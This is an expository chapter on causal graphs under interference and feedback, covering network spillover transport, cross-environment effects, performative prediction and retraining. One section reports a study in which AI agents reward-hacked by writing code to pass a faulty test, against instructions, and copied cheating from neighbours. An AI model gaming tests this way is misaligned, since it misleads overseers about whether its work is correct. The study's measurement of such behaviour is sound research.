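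Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014), in *Causal Diagrams for Interference*, distinguish three kinds of interference:

- Direct interference, where the treatment itself reaches someone else. For example, a person who has seen a nutritionist may cook healthier meals for the whole household.
- Contagion, where one person's outcome affects another's. A vaccine can protect your family by stopping you from catching flu.
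- Allocational interference, where the treatment puts people into groups, such as school classes, whose members then affect one another.

In each case, the graph has to show a whole block of people who may affect one another. This can change which variables researchers need to record. Suppose older people are more likely to get vaccinated, and living with an older person affects the risk of flu. To estimate how a couple's vaccinations affect one partner's risk, researchers need to know both partners' ages, even if each partner's decision depended only on their own age.

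### Moving a spillover effect between networks

*Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* extends selection diagrams to social networks. The goal is to use a randomised experiment in one network to predict a treatment's effects in another, where no experiment has taken place.

The paper's network selection diagram still describes one typical person, but it adds three variables that summarise the person's contacts: their position in the network (such as their number of friends), their friends' average characteristics, and the level of treatment among their friends. One selection node, S_Z, points to the person's own characteristics and treatment. Another, S_G, points to the three network variables, because all three can change when people are connected differently.

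The diagram relies on a condition called stratified interference. Among people with the same background and treatment, the outcome may depend on the level of treatment among their friends, but not on which friends received it. The paper's method, TranCE, uses low, medium and high levels.

The spillover effect is the change in a person's outcome when the level among friends goes from e to e′ and the person's own treatment stays at t. Its average in the new network is

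Σ_w [μ(t, e′, w) − μ(t, e, w)] P*(w)

Here w is a person's background, made up of their own characteristics, their position in the network and their friends' average characteristics. μ(t, e, w) is the average outcome in the experiment for people with background w and treatment levels t and e, and P*(w) is the distribution of backgrounds in the new network. This formula has the same form as the age formula for the Los Angeles trial, and it also requires w to be s-admissible.

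For example, suppose that having many treated friends instead of few makes people with small social circles 4 percentage points more likely to buy insurance, and people with large circles 12 points more likely. If half the people in the experiment have large circles, the average spillover is 8 points. In a network where only a quarter do, the average is 6 points.

The researchers first tested TranCE on real friendship networks from Twitch and Facebook, with simulated treatments and outcomes. Its average error for the spillover effect was 0.38 on Twitch and 0.88 on Facebook. A method that ignores the network, and so presumably predicts no spillover, had errors of 1.29 and 1.41. If those larger errors are close to the true effects, TranCE was off by about 30% on Twitch and 62% on Facebook. In a separate test, TranCE's errors tended to be larger when the structures of the two networks differed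 more (a correlation of about 0.65). Analysts can check how much the structures differ before relying on a prediction.

A harder test used a field experiment by Cai, de Janvry and Sadoulet in rural China, which randomly chose households for an information session about weather insurance. TranCE predicted the effects in each of three regions from data on the other two:

| Effect on insurance take-up, in percentage points | Predicted | 95% interval | Measured in the region |
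|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1, own session | 8.5 | 4.9 to 11.4 | 7.6 |
| Region 2, own session | 6.8 | 2.7 to 9.2 | 7.8 |
| Region 3, own session | 5.6 | 2.6 to 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Region 1, friends' sessions | 3.6 | −3.5 to 8.7 | 4.8 |
| Region 2, friends' sessions | 5.6 | 0.4 to 9.0 | −0.7 |
| Region 3, friends' sessions | 1.5 | −1.4 to 5.8 | 3.0 |

Five of the six intervals contain the measured effect. TranCE accurately predicted the effect of a household's own session, but the evidence on spillover is weak. The spillover intervals for regions 1 and 3 also include zero. TranCE predicted a clear spillover only in region 2, where the experiment measured almost none.

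### When one environment affects another

TranCE allows people to influence one another within each network, but not between networks. The two networks have no people in common, and each person's friends all belong to that person's network.

The paper gives the example of a policy tested in Melbourne and then introduced in Sydney. If many people in Sydney have friends in Melbourne, the experiment may already have affected them, but the recorded level of treatment among their friends would omit the friends in Melbourne. We also can't use the formula to work out how treating people in Melbourne would affect Sydney. We could merge the cities into one network, but then city would be just another characteristic of each person instead of a separate environment.

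The same problem arises with organisations. Suppose two banks each have 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 800 are safe borrowers with a 5% chance of default and 200 are risky ones with a 30% chance. The first bank adopts a model that rejects the risky borrowers, and they all apply to the second bank instead. The second bank now has 800 safe applicants and 400 risky ones, and its expected default rate rises from 10% to 13.3%.

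For the second bank, this is a shift in the mix of applicants, which the graph E → type of borrower → default represents correctly. If the bank records the type of borrower, its predictions remain valid. But the graph does not show that the first bank's model caused the shift, so the second bank can't use the graph to predict what will happen when the first bank next changes its model.

### Cheating among AI agents

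In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied experimentally how AI agents influence one another. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. An agent could submit a correct program, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

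Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, all using the same OpenAI model. In each round, every agent could see the code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others always submitted correct code. On the first problem, the share of the remaining 191 agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

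The gap between 44% and 2% reflects more than influence. In the first of these rounds, at most six agents in each network could have seen the planted cheat, but about 21 agents (11% of 191) cheated. Most of them must have had another reason. They may have cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did when they had seen no earlier work. But when one of six teammates had cheated, 61 of 80 agents (76%) cheated, so seeing a cheat appears to have a large effect.

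These networks also show why the difference between direct interference and contagion matters. If the planted cheater is the treatment, only its six neighbours have a treated neighbour, so TranCE's diagram would allow the planted agent to affect only those six. But in the experiment, agents could copy a cheat from neighbours who had copied it themselves.

How far cheating spreads also depends on the environment. It reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where linked agents tended to have neighbours in common, although the experiment was too small to establish this difference. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents cheated in the last round, compared with 30% without warnings. On a second problem, no agents cheated. Cheating also depends on the model. In smaller tests, seeing one cheat marked as accepted raised the cheating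 rate of the model used in the networks from 44% to 96%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. We could represent these differences with arrows from E, but only in a graph that also has arrows between agents.

### Models that change their own data

A predictive model can also change the data its successor will be trained on. If a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and therefore charges more interest, the customer becomes more likely to default. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative.

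Their framework describes this with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data when a model with settings θ is in use. In causal terms, it is the distribution after an intervention that sets the model to θ. Retraining means repeatedly choosing the model that would have done best on the data produced under the previous one:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ_t)

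A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model.

Suppose a video platform promotes videos that it expects people to watch for longer, and that the average viewing time for one video is 10 minutes plus half the platform's latest prediction.

| Round | Prediction in use | Average viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 18.75 |
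| Stable point | 20 | 20 |

The distance to the stable point halves each round because the feedback is 0.5. If it were 1.5, the predictions would keep growing with each retraining, from 10 to 25 to 47.5 and beyond.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if ε < γ/β. ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss around its best value, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For squared error in the video example, γ equals β and ε is the strength of the feedback, so the condition is that this strength is below 1.

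Without such a condition, there may be no stable point. Suppose drivers crowd onto a road whenever the predicted chance of a traffic jam is below 50%, and avoid it otherwise. A prediction of 0% causes a jam, so the retrained model predicts 100%. The road is then clear, so the next model predicts 0%, and the cycle repeats.

A stable model is also not always the most accurate one. In another of the paper's examples, a prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely. Suppose that half of borrowers are risky and half are safe. Risky borrowers have a 70% chance of default, plus one-fifth of the amount by which the bank's prediction exceeds 50%. Safe borrowers are the mirror image, starting from 30%. The stable predictions are 75% and 25%, which match the actual default rates. But predictions of 83% and 17% have a lower squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), even though the actual rates are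 then 77% and 23%. The more extreme predictions make the outcomes easier to predict. (They also cause more risky borrowers to default, which the measure of error ignores.)

### Strong feedback

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can still converge when feedback is strong, if the training method penalises large predictions. With feedback of 1.5 and a suitable penalty, the prediction in the video example converges to 4 minutes, although people then watch for 16. A video with twice the underlying appeal, 20 minutes instead of 10, gets a prediction of 8. The predictions are much too low, but they rank the videos correctly.

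This requires the feedback to be equally strong for every video. Suppose a second video has a slightly higher appeal of 12 minutes but feedback of only 0.5. With the same penalty, its prediction converges to 3.4, so the platform ranks it below the first video. In Hardt's analysis of unequal feedback, the stable predictions need not be proportional to the underlying signal.

Hardt also applies this approach to language models that learn partly from the output of earlier versions. If each round's training data consist of 10% real text and 90% output from the latest model, the difference between the model's output and real text shrinks by 10% a round, falling by 90% after 22 rounds. If developers instead keep all the old data and add the same mixture to it each round, the same reduction takes billions of rounds. Both results assume that each round has enough data for the model to learn that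 data's distribution exactly.

### Environments with causes inside the system

We could represent the video example with an environment node by treating each round as an environment and drawing E → viewing time. E is exogenous within a single round, because the platform chooses the model before anyone watches, but not across rounds, because viewing times in round 1 determine the model in round 2, which affects viewing times in round 2.

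Viewing time influences the retrained model, which violates the exogeneity assumption. Mooij and colleagues can drop this assumption because their framework allows other variables to cause the context. But a single graph of all the rounds would then contain a cycle from the model to viewing time and back.

The loss of exogeneity also limits how a developer can correct for the shift. Many of the earlier corrections use unlabelled data from the new environment, but here that environment doesn't exist until the developer deploys the model, and it depends on which model they deploy.

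*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) classifies feedback loops by what a model's decisions change. A bank's lending decisions may change whether people repay, which is represented by an arrow from E to the outcome. They may also change people's finances, which is represented by an arrow from E to the inputs. If the bank records repayment only for the loans it grants, its decisions also change which cases enter the next training set, which is a form of selection.

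### Recording the predictions

A stable relation may still be usable if the data include the predictions themselves. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) uses a graph in which the inputs affect the outcome both directly and through the prediction, while the choice of model affects the outcome only through the prediction. Changing the model changes P(outcome | inputs), which is a concept shift. P(outcome | inputs, prediction) stays the same, because conditioning on the inputs and the prediction blocks every path from the model to the outcome.

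The stable relation is hard to learn from data because a model's inputs usually determine its prediction exactly. Suppose a model always predicts 2x for a person with input x, and the average outcome is 3x. The average outcome might be 3x whatever the model predicts, or it might be x plus the prediction. The old data fit both possibilities, but if a new model predicts x, the average outcome is 3x in the first case and 2x in the second.

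Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations that can resolve this: the predictions include some randomness, the deployed model is more complex than the direct relation between inputs and outcome, or the predictions take only a few values. In the last case, people with nearly identical inputs can receive different predictions, for example when a bank offers only a few interest rates.

The graph also assumes that the prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else. This is doubtful on a video platform, where promoting one video leaves less room for the others.

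### Feedback combined with outside change

Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, relax this by mixing a response to the model with a change from outside:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

P_t is a distribution that the model does not affect, and α_t is its share of the data at time t. A larger α_t weakens the feedback, so retraining can work even when the data respond more strongly to the model. But the stable point now moves, and the bound on retraining's accumulated excess loss grows with the total distance the stable point moves.

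Suppose the fixed part of viewing time in the video example starts at 10 minutes and rises by 1 minute each round, while the feedback stays at 0.5. The retrained model's prediction eventually lags 2 minutes behind the actual viewing time in every round. Without feedback, it would lag by only 1 minute.

Outside change also makes the feedback harder to measure. In the original example, Hardt's method can calculate the strength of the feedback from two updates. The prediction rises by 10 and then by 5, so the feedback is 5/10 = 0.5, and the platform can jump to the stable point of 20. If the fixed part rises from 10 to 11 between the updates, the second increase is 6. The same calculation then gives feedback of 0.6 and a stable point of 25, but the true stable point at that time is 22 and still rising.

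### Drawing every unit at every time

A common reply to these problems is to draw a larger graph. For the video platform, we can unroll time by giving each round its own nodes:

viewing time 1 → model 2 → viewing time 2 → model 3 → …

This graph has no cycle, and d-separation works as usual. Ogburn and VanderWeele represent contagion in the same way, with a node for each person's health on each day. For the two banks, we can draw separate nodes for each and add an arrow from the first bank's model to the second bank's applicants. The notation can express all these cases, but the larger graph has drawbacks.

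The first problem is size. Vaid's networks need 1,280 nodes to represent the submissions of 256 agents over five rounds, with up to six arrows from neighbours into each submission after the first round. Fifty hospitals that might all affect one another need up to 2,450 arrows between hospitals for each time step, even with only one variable per hospital. Bhadra and Schweinberger (2025), in *Causal Inference Under Network Interference*, note that if anyone's treatment can affect anyone else, each of N people has 2^N potential outcomes, one for every way of assigning the treatment. With 20 people, each person has more than a million potential outcomes.

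The second difficulty is collecting enough data. Ogburn, Shpitser and Lee (2018), in *Causal inference, social networks, and chain graphs*, note that an unrolled graph requires measurements frequent enough that influence cannot pass through two people in one time step. Outside online networks, researchers can usually observe people only once or a few times. Bhadra and Schweinberger explain that with a single snapshot, researchers cannot tell whether one friend influenced the other, the influence ran the other way, or something unrecorded affected both.

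Missing time steps also remove the independences that make a graph useful. In Vaid's clustered networks, an agent can influence 6 others after one round, 18 after two, 36 after three and 60 after four. If we saw only the last round, distant agents could still share hidden causes from earlier rounds. When every outcome may depend on every other, describing the joint distribution of nine yes-or-no outcomes takes 511 numbers, and describing that of 256 outcomes takes about 10^77.

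Third, there are fewer independent observations. Ogburn and VanderWeele explain that the sample size for estimating effects is the number of separate blocks, not the number of people. Vaid's network experiment included 9,167 agents but only 12 independent networks. A study of one connected social network has a sample size of 1 unless the researchers make further assumptions.

The most useful such assumption is that the same mechanism applies to every unit at every time step. If each agent responds in the same way to the number of neighbours who cheat, thousands of arrows share a few parameters. The video example has only two, the fixed part and the feedback, so two updates can be enough. Vaid's agents and a company's own retraining records are favourable cases because every step is logged. Data on friendships between people are less favourable because they often lack both the steps and the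 reasons why people differ.

Ogburn and colleagues propose chain graphs as a simpler approximation. These combine arrows with undirected lines, which represent mutual dependence without specifying who influenced whom. They applied chain graphs to decisions by the nine justices of the US Supreme Court between 1994 and 2004. The model has one parameter for each justice and one for each pair, so it describes the nine votes in a case with 45 parameters instead of 511. The approximation is most plausible when the group has had time to reach an equilibrium, as the justices may have done by the time they vote. *An Approach to Causal Inference over Stochastic Networks* (2021) similarly justifies it for networks that change slowly. It is less suitable for Vaid's networks, where cheating was still spreading in the last round.

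Drawing every site as its own node also creates a problem for methods that compare environments, because they treat each hospital or state as separate evidence. If every site can affect every other, the sites form one system that researchers have observed once. The second bank could draw an arrow from its competitor's model to its own applicants, but to estimate that model's effect, it would need records of when the model changed and enough changes to separate their effects from everything else that happened at the time.
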